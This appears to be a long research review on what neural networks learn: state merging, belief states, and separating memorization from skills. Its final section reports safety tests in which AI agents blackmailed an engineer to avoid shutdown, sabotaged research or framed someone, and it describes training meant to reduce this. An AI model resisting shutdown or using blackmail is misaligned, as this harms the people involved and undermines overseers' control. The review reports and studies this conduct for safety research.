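A machine with finitely many states can still be the wrong one. The 21-state machine from the first section fits every training string but fails on the eleventh digit. The network avoids this failure when a long string ends in the same state as a shorter one. Suppose 1100000011 ends in the same state as 110000. The training set contains continuations of 110000, so the network has learned how to continue from that state and will correctly handle an eleventh digit after 1100000011.

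Van Rossem and Saxe explain the mergers by the smoothness of the network, in which similar activations produce similar outputs. Suppose two strings have similar activations and the same correct answer, but the network gets only one of them right. A quick way for gradient descent to fix the other is to move its activations toward those of the string that already works. The same pull operates through every continuation that the two strings share. Two strings can merge only if they have the same correct answer after each of these continuations, and if, roughly,

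C < N × G^(n − m)

Here N is the number of shared continuations in the training set, m is the length of the shorter string, and n is the length of the shortest continuation (zero in this task). G is the factor by which reading a digit shrinks the distance between two sets of activations at the start of training. It is below 1 and decreases with smaller initial weights. C is an unknown constant that depends on the network. With G = 0.5, the right-hand side is 8N for three-digit strings and 256N for eight-digit strings. Mergers should therefore occur only with enough data, small initial weights and fairly long strings.

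All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future answer. This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because the network had fitted all the training answers, which it couldn't have done if strings with different answers shared a state. The other conditions also held, and that is better evidence. Short strings stayed separate. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the size of the initial weights, accuracy on 100-digit strings jumped from chance to perfect at a sharp boundary. The networks that scored at chance had also fitted their training strings, but with a tree.

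The finished machine still had many more than two states, because many pairs of equivalent states never merged. The extra states were harmless, and a standard procedure for removing duplicates reduced the machine to the usual two states, one for odd and one for even.

The theory also offers a reason why the tree comes first. If the activations of two equivalent strings change at different speeds during training, they move farther apart before the pull brings them together.

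A network's states can keep merging after it reaches perfect accuracy. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, trained recurrent networks to recognize seven simple artificial languages. The networks reached perfect accuracy on longer, unseen strings within two passes through the data. With further training, accuracy stayed the same, but the number of distinct states tended to fall for six of the seven languages, with some sharp temporary rises.

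Transformers are harder to study this way because they don't have to carry a single state forward. When van Rossem and Saxe trained one on modular subtraction, its internal activations showed no clear mergers, but a similar pattern of growth and merging appeared in its attention. Attention determines how much the model draws on each earlier token.

### Belief states and how to look for them

Most experiments on transformers use hidden Markov models, which produce text from a hidden state that changes at random. A reader can't see the state, but can work out how probable each state is given the text so far. These probabilities are called the belief state. Two histories with the same belief state give the same probabilities for future text, so they can be merged, just as histories with the same causal state are in the theory of merging.

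Here is an invented process with two hidden states, A and B. It writes a 1 with probability 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B. After each digit it stays in its state with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. An ideal observer updates the belief by the rule

new belief in s′ ∝ Σₛ (belief in s) × P(digit | s) × P(s → s′)

Suppose the observer starts by giving states A and B equal probability, and the first digit is a 1. State A would produce it with probability 0.9 and state B with probability 0.2, so the probability that the process was in A rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or 0.818. The process may then switch states, so the probability that it is in A at the next step is 0.8 × 0.818 + 0.2 × 0.182 = 0.691.

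| Text so far | Belief in A | Probability that 1 comes next |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.691 | 0.684 |
| 11 | 0.746 | 0.722 |
| 110 | 0.361 | 0.453 |

To find out whether a transformer tracks such beliefs, researchers record its activations at each token and look for a fixed weighted sum of them that reproduces the ideal observer's belief. They then test those weights on held-out text. The usual score, R², is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction no better than always giving the average belief. Adam Shai and colleagues used this method in 2024 to find belief states in small transformers.

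A high score doesn't necessarily show that a model represents belief states, for at least two reasons. In the invented process, the next-digit probability (the last column of the table) is 0.2 + 0.7 × the belief in A, so a model that represented only that probability would get a perfect score. A stronger test uses a process in which different belief states can give the same next-digit probability, like the one in the theory section that writes digits in groups of three.

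The other explanation is that the readout itself computes the belief about the hidden state. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained 15 small transformers on hidden Markov models with four states until they predicted almost as well as an ideal observer. The readout scored 0.78–0.93, depending on how clearly the tokens revealed the state. But it was about equally accurate on untrained transformers of the same design with random weights, and a readout from just the last four tokens did as well or better. Apparently, transformers with random weights preserve enough of the recent text for the readout to compute the belief from it.

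X got more informative results by intervening on the model's activations, which can show that the model uses information and not just that a readout can find it there. Replacing the activations with those from another text changed the model's prediction much less when the other text was in the same state, as judged by the model's activations, than when it was in a different one. This difference was large when the tokens revealed the state clearly and almost disappeared when they didn't.

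### Tracking several hidden parts separately

Text usually depends on several hidden things at once, such as the topic, the grammar of the current sentence and the mood of the speaker. A model could track the probability of every combination of these, or track each one separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which method transformers use.

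The researchers ran five hidden processes in parallel, each equivalent in size to one with three hidden states. Each process produced a symbol at every step, and each possible combination of five symbols had its own token, 432 in all. The token labels did not reveal that tokens were made of separate symbols. There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations of hidden states, so a belief about them takes 242 numbers, since the probabilities add up to one. If the five processes are independent, two numbers for each are enough, 10 in total, because the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities.

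The transformers learned the compact version. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activations, whereas the full version would have needed 135. Each process had its own two dimensions, nearly at right angles to those of the others. The main models had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full version, but models with 480 gave similar results. Recurrent networks also tended to track the processes separately, though less clearly as they got larger.

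When the processes are independent, the compact version loses no information, so this result alone doesn't show that a model would use it at the expense of accuracy. Shai and colleagues therefore added noise by replacing some tokens with random ones. If a token is very unlikely given what the observer believes about the first process, it may be a random replacement, in which case it also reveals nothing about the other four. The noise thus links the observer's beliefs about the five processes, and tracking them separately loses useful information.

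At every noise level, the models still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With more noise, they later expanded into additional dimensions and predicted better. When the noise affected 20% of tokens, they stayed close to the compact version throughout. Van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent network followed the opposite order, separating everything first and merging later. This suggests that networks don't always memorize distinctions first and simplify afterwards.

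Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended the result to processes that influence each other, such as two agents who each respond to the other's last action. If each agent has three hidden states and one also has three possible actions, the full joint belief takes 26 numbers, while separate beliefs take 10 in total. Their transformer kept a separate belief about each agent. When the team replaced its belief about one agent with a belief from a different history, its prediction moved about 98% of the way to the correct one for the new combination. Control was less precise for some of the other pairs of agents they tried. They also found that the separation can break down when the observer sees only a coarser version of the agents' behavior. This is a reason for caution about natural text, which leaves much of the underlying process unrecorded.

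### Pretrained models given an unfamiliar process

The transformers described so far each learned a single process during training. Two teams instead prompted ordinary pretrained language models with a long string of letters generated by a hidden Markov model, without further training. To predict the letters, a model has to infer the process from the prompt while tracking its hidden state.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with up to 9 billion parameters on 40 such processes, 30 of them newly designed. Each prompt was 20,000 letters long. Predictions improved for the first 5,000–10,000 letters and then leveled off. After that point, the best readouts of the belief state from the models' activations scored between 0.83 and 0.99.

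The team's controls address most of the objections above. Readouts fitted to shuffled or random beliefs scored very low. In two of the four families of processes, the activations also gave a better estimate of the belief than any linear readout of the true next-letter probabilities could. In another family, this advantage vanished, as expected, because beliefs and next-letter probabilities carry the same information there. Text in which each letter depended at most on the one before still produced surprisingly high scores in most families, so part of the 0.83–0.99 probably reflects recent letters rather than the full belief.

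When Balcells and colleagues overwrote the belief in the later layers, the models' predictions moved toward those the new belief implied. A random belief had no such effect. However, any belief also implies a next-letter prediction, and the team could not show that the rest of the belief influences the model's later outputs. They had also selected processes the models could predict well.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments but reached the more skeptical conclusion that the models don't carry out optimal inference, even where using a longer history would improve their predictions. They compared the predictions of 12 models on 75 processes with those of several known methods. No method matched the models everywhere, but methods that use only a short window of recent tokens came closest overall. In one Qwen model, swapping in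 the internal estimates of a four-token method changed the model's predictions more reliably than swapping in those of competing methods.

In some cases, a readout could also recover beliefs that the model didn't use. On a process whose state changes slowly, the readout already worked in the first three layers of the Qwen model, but replacing all the activations there at the current token didn't steer the prediction. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted poorly, the readout scored well and the same replacement failed entirely.

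The two sets of results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. In the invented process with states A and B, each chance to switch shrinks the difference between two beliefs to 60% of its size, so digits from more than about ten steps back hardly matter. A model that computed its belief from the last ten digits would be almost indistinguishable from an ideal observer. Balcells and colleagues found that on their four main examples, the largest Qwen model predicted about as well as a method limited to the last 4–11 letters. Most plausibly, these models hold an approximate belief based mostly on recent text. A process like the Even Process would be a harder test because no fixed window is always enough.

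### A hidden variable planted in ordinary prose

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) puts a known hidden variable into readable prose, which is much closer to natural text than strings of letters are. A language model from Google wrote 400,000 short documents. At every token, a program nudged the model's activations in one of eight directions, each linked to some unrelated feature of text. The hidden variable determined the direction. It moved around a ring of eight states, staying put with probability 0.95 and otherwise moving to a neighboring state.

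Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the documents alone. An observer with full knowledge of the ring and the writing model could identify the current state 76.2% of the time. A readout from the new model's activations identified it correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing, and had an R² of 0.49 for the full belief.

Most of this doesn't require knowledge of the ring. The readout from a second model, trained on text where the variable could jump from any state to any other, still reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52% on the original documents. That model had learned to recognize the eight nudges, which is most of the task when a state lasts about 20 tokens. The remaining difference of 0.08 depends on knowing which state tends to follow which. As expected, it disappeared when Jerpelea looked only at the text before the variable's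 first move.

The average activations for each state gave the clearest sign that the model had learned the ring. These averages again used only text before the first move, to exclude traces of neighboring states. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states in a ring, the true order fitted the averages best. In the second model and in one trained on text without nudges, the true order did not stand out. However, the ring accounted for only 38% of the variation between the averages, and without interventions we can't tell whether the model uses it.

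### Merging without a shortage of capacity

A model with too few states has to merge some histories, as the theory section explained. In these experiments, networks with capacity to spare merged histories too. The results therefore mostly count against the idea that networks learn the process behind their data because their capacity is limited.

Van Rossem and Saxe's network is the most convincing case because it had already stored the complete tree when the mergers began. A network of the same size with larger initial weights kept the tree permanently, so size can't explain the difference. Their theory assumes only gradient descent and a smooth network, with no penalty on large weights and no random noise. Shai and colleagues also trained without weight decay, and their wider models used about 11 of 480 dimensions. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Jerpelea's model could hold roughly 400 million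 bits, or nearly 4 bits for every token in its training set. That may have been enough to memorize much of the text, but the model still learned the ring.

Merging histories does not lower the training loss, but the way gradient descent reaches a low loss can still favor it. A tight limit on capacity may add to this pressure. The merging in the odd-or-even network lost no information, whereas a network that is short of capacity must also merge histories with different futures. Shai's noisy experiments show that training can produce such lossy compression, at least temporarily, even when the network has capacity to spare.

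### Good predictions from badly merged histories

Because merging depends on the training conditions, it can fail even in a model that predicts very well. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, with each sequence listing the start, the destination and then the turns. The models' top choice was a legal turn almost 100% of the time, and a readout could identify the current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

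Checking whether a model's next moves are legal is a weak test of whether it tracks the board. Vafa's team illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. Differences between positions affect which moves are legal only many moves later, when a column fills.

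The team therefore tested longer continuations. The model should allow the same continuations after two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, but different ones if the routes have reached different places. The table gives the scores, where 1 is perfect, and the share of trips that stayed valid when each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

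| Training routes | Same place treated alike | Differences between places found | Valid trips with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest paths with varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Without detours, all three models produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. The low scores in the first two rows partly reflect what those models had to learn. A driver who always takes the shortest path never needs most legal turns. When traffic varies, earlier turns can reveal which streets are slow that day, so two routes to the same corner may rightly lead to different predictions. Neither of these reasons explains why performance collapsed under detours, where the models chose turns that don't exist.

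The random-walk model told different places apart almost perfectly but treated equivalent routes alike only half the time. The odd-or-even network also had duplicate states, but its duplicates always gave the same answers. Variety in the training data seems to matter more than volume. The traffic model was trained on 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-path model and did no better. Vafa's team found the same with the board game Othello. A model trained on randomly generated games treated equivalent openings alike, while one trained on championship games mostly did not.

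*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how a trained model handles a new task. A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems learned to predict planetary positions almost perfectly. The team then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them varied between samples of solar systems and never matched Newton's law. Calculating the force requires the planet's mass, which the model had little chance to infer from positions because a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit. This may explain some errors on unfamiliar systems, but not the poor results for our own solar system, where the team supplied 1% of the true forces as examples.

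For Othello, the team labeled every board position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned models on a few labeled games, and had them predict the labels for other games. A model that relies on board positions should predict the same label for two games that have reached the same position. A transformer trained on 20 million games did this no more consistently than one with random initial weights. It was also more likely to predict the same label for different positions, especially those with the same legal next moves. When the team fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often had errors but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones.

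This kind of test measures which features a model reuses most readily, so a model could represent the full board and still do badly. But the errors are consistent with the training task. A transformer can process the whole game again before every move, so at any given point it may need to compute little more than which moves are legal next, whereas a recurrent network has to carry forward everything that will matter later. This difference might explain why, in a simpler task about movement along a line, the transformer's predictions depended less closely on the true positions than those of any recurrent design Vafa and colleagues tested, though the same ranking did not appear in Othello.

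## Inside the weights: whether memorized text and general skills can be separated

In most of the experiments so far, researchers infer what a model has learned by examining its outputs or activations. They can also edit its weights. If a model stores memorized text separately from its general skills, deleting the text should leave the skills intact.

### Curvature for one document and for many

Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* describes an attempt to do this by a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The attempt relies on how the loss changes when someone moves the weights of a trained model. A direction is a way of changing many weights together in fixed proportions. For a small move of size d along a direction, the loss rises by roughly

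increase in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × d²

The same move therefore does much more damage in a sharply curved direction than in a flat one.

Earlier research had found that the loss on a single memorized document is sharply curved, because reciting a text exactly depends on precise weights. Goodfire points out that averaging over many documents reverses the picture. Hardly any other document uses those weights, so moving them barely changes the average loss. Here is an invented example with 1,000 documents:

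| What the direction does | Documents that use it | Curvature for each of them | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recites one document | 1 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Adds numbers | 10 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Handles grammar | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

The reciting direction is 50 times as curved as the grammar direction for the document that the model recites, but only a twentieth as curved when averaged over all documents. The example also shows that the measure can't distinguish a memorized text from a rule for addition that few documents need, because both get the same average.

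### Removing the flat directions

The full study, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, applied this idea to OLMo 2 7B. Computing every curvature exactly is impractical for a model of this size, so the team used an approximation called K-FAC:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix, record the incoming activations and the gradients at its output, which measure how the loss responds to changes there.
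2. Find the main directions of variation among the activations and among the gradients, with a number for the strength of each.
3. Pair every activation direction with every gradient direction. Each pair is one component of the matrix, and the product of its two strengths estimates its curvature.
4. Keep the most curved components until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

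If the strengths were 4 and 1 for the gradients and 3 and 1 for the activations, the four components would have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first makes up 60% of the total, so the edit would delete the other three. Real networks are similarly lopsided. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) notes that they typically have a few stiff directions and many nearly flat ones.

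The team edited two feed-forward matrices in each of three of the model's 32 layers. Before the edit, the model completed 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages word for word, and afterwards it completed 3.4%. The team had used similar passages to choose which layers to edit, so a better test is a set of famous historical quotes that played no part in that choice. Recitation of these quotes fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method, which learns to suppress a given list of passages, left it at 60%.

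Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Math | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

This is a striking result for such a simple edit, but the edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Average loss rose from about 4.25 to 4.51 bits per token, almost as high as that of the unedited OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters. The edit therefore reduced general predictive ability about as much as shrinking the model to a seventh of its size. A great many documents depend on at least some of the deleted components, even though each component may matter to only a few.

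Curvature may not be essential either. The team also tried deleting the components of a matrix that had the smallest effect on its output, a measure that requires no data. In the 7B model, this edit reduced recitation of the quotes to 17.5%, nearly as low as with the curvature edit, and harmed general prediction slightly less. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1B model, where it reduced recitation to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the other edit.

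### What the arithmetic errors imply

In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model produced the same reasoning as the original, including the correct products 80 and 160, but then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260. After the edit, the model's score on a hard math exam fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on the computer science part of the same exam stayed at about 26%.

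The study considers it possible that the model had been looking up its sums in a memorized table, but also that arithmetic uses precise, specialized machinery. In the invented example above, the addition rule has a low average curvature only because few documents need it. A circuit like the one that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition would be a general method for sums but useless for most text. Slightly disturbing a model is also more likely to spoil its arithmetic than its prose, because a sum has only one right answer, while in prose the model can often choose another acceptable word.

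*CurvDelta* (2026) adds evidence that flat directions can hold skills. It restricts fine-tuning to directions in which the loss on the text to be preserved has low curvature. Models trained this way still improved at mathematical reasoning and code generation. The arithmetic errors therefore show that sums depend on narrowly used weights, but those weights could contain stored answers, a procedure or a mixture of rules of thumb. A better test would compare the edit's effects on common and rare sums. If the model relied on stored answers, the edit should mostly damage those for rare sums.

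In the study, accuracy on questions about who runs a given company, one of the rarest kinds of fact tested, fell by 78% after the edit. Accuracy on common kinds, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. A model has to store both kinds, so the edit evidently separates rarely used knowledge from widely used knowledge better than it separates memory from reasoning.

The evidence that logic survived is mostly benchmark accuracy, but a model can reach a correct answer through faulty steps. The study presents one Boolean problem as an improvement because the edited model answered correctly where the original had failed. However, the edited model grouped the expression wrongly and evaluated "False or not True" as true, mistakes that happened not to affect the result.

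### Exceptions that run through the rule

The same team edited an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The edit reduced recall of these wrong labels from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised the share of these images that the classifier labeled correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%. The classifier had apparently learned enough to recognize many of these images even while it was giving the memorized label.

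*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examined how a memorized exception and a general rule can coexist in this way. The researchers trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers in 5% of the training examples. One example gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. In a second task, the models answered questions such as "Who is the boss of the boss of Adam?", again after training on some wrong answers. To answer a new question like this, the model has to identify Adam's boss first.

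By step 4,000 of training, the addition model gave the correct answers even for the examples with wrong labels. After step 5,000 it began to memorize those labels, but it kept computing the correct answers. When the team read the first digit of the answer from the third of the model's four layers, they got the correct digit for about 50% of the memorized examples and the memorized digit for about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were roughly 0% and 100%.

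In the task about people, the circuit for the general rule was almost entirely contained in the circuit for the exceptions. Du and colleagues then erased the identity of the intermediate person from the model's activations. This substantially reduced recall of the memorized answers, even though a model that looked them up directly from the question wouldn't need this information. The erasure did more damage to the answers to new questions.

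The model's ability to add depended much less on memorization than memorization depended on it. To store the incorrect sum 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the model had changed the activity of existing neurons for that input. The activity of the most influential neuron fell from 2.07 to 0.18. When the team replaced the activations in the upper feed-forward layers with those from a copy saved before memorization, the model lost most of its memorized answers but still added new numbers correctly.

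The odd-or-even task with 20 reversed answers shows how this can happen. Suppose a network stores each exception as an instruction to flip the two-state machine's answer. Breaking the machine would also spoil the answers to the exceptions, but deleting the instructions would leave the machine intact. Memorized material can therefore be removable even when it shares circuits with general skills. However, Du and colleagues had an earlier copy of the model to work from, which someone editing a finished model usually doesn't have.

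### Repeated stories and random strings

An arbitrary exception is also unusually easy to remove. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. In a comparison run, the repeated material included random strings of tokens. The team then used two standard methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorized text and switch them off. Removing the memorized stories harmed the models' predictions of new stories more than removing the random strings did.

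Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simplified network, that gradient descent stores text by reusing general features even when separate ones are available. To prevent this, they reserve certain neurons for each repeated document during training and keep those neurons inactive for other documents. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, switching off these neurons after training closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories. The models still predicted new text as well as normally trained ones. Transformers can thus store much of their memorized text separately from general skills, but ordinary training doesn't seem to make them do so. The method requires developers to identify repeated documents in advance.

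How a model stores a memorized passage may also depend on how many copies of it are in the training data. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) estimated how training updates affect passages that Pythia models can recite. For passages with more than five copies, updates from other text tended to undo the memorization, so the model probably needed the copies to restore it. For passages with at most five copies, updates from other text had almost no effect on average, as if the model stored those passages in directions that little else uses. The study sampled only 32 passages of each kind per model.

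Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, in *Guess or Recall?*, doubt that these rarer passages form a distinct category. They trained classifiers to recognize types of recited passage from Pythia's attention patterns. The classifiers often confused rare passages with other types, but they reliably separated passages that a model had to recall from those it could largely guess from the prompt. Guessing mainly involved the lower layers, and recall involved links between neighboring tokens in the upper layers. A test that counts both as recitation combines two processes, and an edit might suppress one far better than the other.

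### Memorization in bursts

Even the order in which models memorize text seems to depend on patterns. In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on mixed datasets for several passes. The models memorized each part of the mixture in a distinct burst, and the parts came in a consistent order. They didn't accumulate sequences at a steady rate or simply retain whatever they had seen last.

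Patterns that were easy to learn tended to help with unseen data, while more complex ones didn't. When the data had weak patterns or none, larger models sometimes memorized later than smaller ones, which Panwar and colleagues call "overthinking". This seems at odds with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that larger models need fewer exposures to memorize random strings.

A pattern that only identifies which training sequence a model is reading can help the model memorize that sequence without helping it predict anything new. Among 1,000 random strings of digits, the first six digits are almost always enough to identify a string. A thousand stories that begin "Once upon a time there was a little girl" are much harder to tell apart. In the master's thesis *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, Álvarez Lucendo (2026) found conditions in which transformers memorized random tokens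 faster than natural language. In artificial data, the speed of memorization depended on how many earlier tokens a model had to combine to determine the continuation. Similar changes to natural text had no detectable effect, perhaps because ordinary prose contains many overlapping clues.

### Facts learned by rote and used later

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, used invented facts to test whether a model can use memorized material outside its original wording. They trained a pretrained Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on lines such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] was a meaningless token. Each of the five relations had its own token and 100 pairs of names. The model went through all the pairs 20 times.

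The team then fine-tuned the model for one pass over half of the pairs, using one ordinary question for each relation, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy on new wordings rose from 36% to 76%, and reached 91% with ten training prompts per relation. The model also answered correctly in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although it was fine-tuned only in English. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, improved in the same way.

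Fine-tuning worked better after more rote learning. For facts about authors, accuracy on new wordings was 35% when fine-tuning followed three passes of rote learning and 98% when it followed 20. Even a single fact with a single question, repeated eight times, brought accuracy to 76%.

These results show that heavily memorized facts can remain flexible, but the rote phase did contain some structure. All the mother–child pairs shared one token, which effectively marked them as belonging together. The model's internal representations of the five relations moved apart during rote learning, before any question had given the relations a meaning. A model trained on pairs of names without the token failed to generalize later. The model had also already learned what a mother is, in several languages. Fine-tuning mainly had to connect [X] to that concept, which is a much smaller step than discovering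 a new rule.

But after learning to reverse some of the mother–child facts, the model could reverse only 26% of the others. It also extended false claims as readily as true ones. When Wu and colleagues trained it to say that 50 of the mothers abused their children, it began to say the same about the other 50.

### Two mechanisms or a spectrum

A model's weights probably lie on a spectrum, from those that serve a few documents to those that serve nearly all of them. The evidence counts against one set of weights for stored text and another for skills. Du's exceptions relied on the steps of the general rule, and Ghosal's stories were hard to remove without making the model worse at predicting other stories. But memory and skill are not completely mixed, since Goodfire's edit removed most recitation and left scores on logical reasoning nearly unchanged. The edit also spared common facts, which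 supports a spectrum because a model has to memorize common facts just as it does rare ones.

The activations are stronger evidence for a spectrum than the graded task scores. In one layer of OLMo 2 7B, the flatter half of the directions responded only about 23% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text, so the same directions were clearly active for both. The task scores alone wouldn't establish a spectrum, because a task that used two entirely separate mechanisms would also score in the middle. For example, if a word problem needs three calculations and each stays correct after an edit 89% of the time, about 70% of the answers will stay correct, even if the edit leaves the reasoning untouched.

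It is hard to show by removal that a text is gone, because an edit may only block the usual route to it. Goodfire's team expects that further training could bring suppressed passages back. It is equally hard to show that a surviving skill never used the deleted weights, because the model may have a second way of doing the task. A network that contained both the lookup table and the two-state machine would still answer every training string after an experimenter deleted either one, so the experimenter would need longer strings to tell which one was left.

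## Fine-tuning experiments: which kind of learning stays safe in new situations

Developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good behavior, but they can't write an example for every situation in which people will use it. The model can fail in the situations they leave out for two reasons. It may have learned to behave well only on prompts like those in the examples. Or it may have learned the wrong general rule, which it then applies to new situations.

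Both problems can occur in the odd-or-even task. The machine that stops after ten digits has the first, and a learner that has seen too few examples and answers "odd" for every string of ones has the second.

### Refusals with and without reasons

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran into the first problem in tests of AI agents, models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. In fictional scenarios, agents built on several companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train such behavior away. In the main experiments, three kinds of test gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It took the unethical option 22% of the time.

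The team first trained the model on the right behavior in similar scenarios. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant with a strong goal could achieve it by unethical means, and kept only those where the assistant declined to. Training on these reduced the rate to 15%, a small gain for so many examples of the desired choice.

The team then generated new responses with an extra instruction telling the assistant to think carefully about its role, be open about its uncertainty and respect society's rules. They deleted the instruction before training. The assistant declined the temptation in both datasets, but in the second it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. Training on the second dataset reduced the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when the team cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

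The most efficient dataset hardly resembled the tests. In each example, a user with a reasonable goal could achieve it by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gives the user careful advice. Only the user faces the temptation, and the model uses no tools.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Unethical choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
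| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows have the same result, but the advice dataset achieved it with only a twenty-eighth of the text. It also produced the best overall score on a broader automated audit of misbehavior. Training on scenarios close to the tests did not improve scores on held-out audits, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have thought the model much safer than it was. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never used blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better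 evidence.

### Reciting a constitution and acting on it

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning. They therefore trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

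The team worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. To check, they trained a series of models on different amounts and mixtures of these documents, then gave each a small amount of ordinary chat training. They tested each model with questions about the constitution's content, open-ended questions about the model's own values, and the blackmail test. Models that recalled the content better also tended to do better on the values questions and the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models had "somewhat" internalized the text.

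This counts against pure recitation, which would have improved recall without changing the blackmail rate. But reading more documents could have improved all three measures without better recall causing the better behavior. Recall can also improve without values improving. In later reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, recall improved but scores on open-ended questions did not. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

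Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) give a more general reason for caution about the open-ended answers. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, they argue that a model's answers about a described scenario poorly predict what an agent built on it would do. A questionnaire might state that a company will replace the model tomorrow and ask whether the model would secretly copy itself. A real agent might have to notice the replacement in an email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and would have no list of options. They acknowledge that the question is still empirically open.

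The advice experiment suggests at least some link between talking and acting, because training on conversations improved what agents did with tools. The blackmail test is closer to real use than a questionnaire, but it is still a staged scenario and can't show how Claude behaves in situations that nobody has thought to stage.

### Safe behavior on unfamiliar tasks

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safety may be intrinsically harder to transfer than skill. For example, a drone may have to fly to different targets. In open air, moving the target a little changes the best route only a little. If the drone must avoid forbidden zones, the same move can put the target behind one and change the whole route, so a learner needs more examples to work out how the route depends on the target.

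They make this precise with the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the best behavior to the change in the task that caused it. If moving a task setting by 0.1 can change the best control setting by up to 0.5, the constant is at least 5. Functions with higher constants are generally harder to learn from examples. For a standard problem in control theory, they proved a lower limit on how much the constant rises with the safety requirement of performing well under the worst possible disturbances.

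In the simplest case, with one dimension and the other constants set to 1, the limit is

constant with safety ≥ constant without safety / (6a)

Here a is the share of the system's state that carries over from one step to the next, and the proof requires it to be below about 0.26. At a = 0.05, the constant for the safe version is at least 3.3 times the constant for the version without safety. At a = 0.25, the lower bound is only 0.67 times, so the safe version could be easier. In the team's simulations, however, the constant was consistently higher with safety.

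They then trained agents to imitate teachers that either ignored safety or took it into account. The errors measure how far an agent's actions were from its teacher's, on different scales for the drone and the language model.

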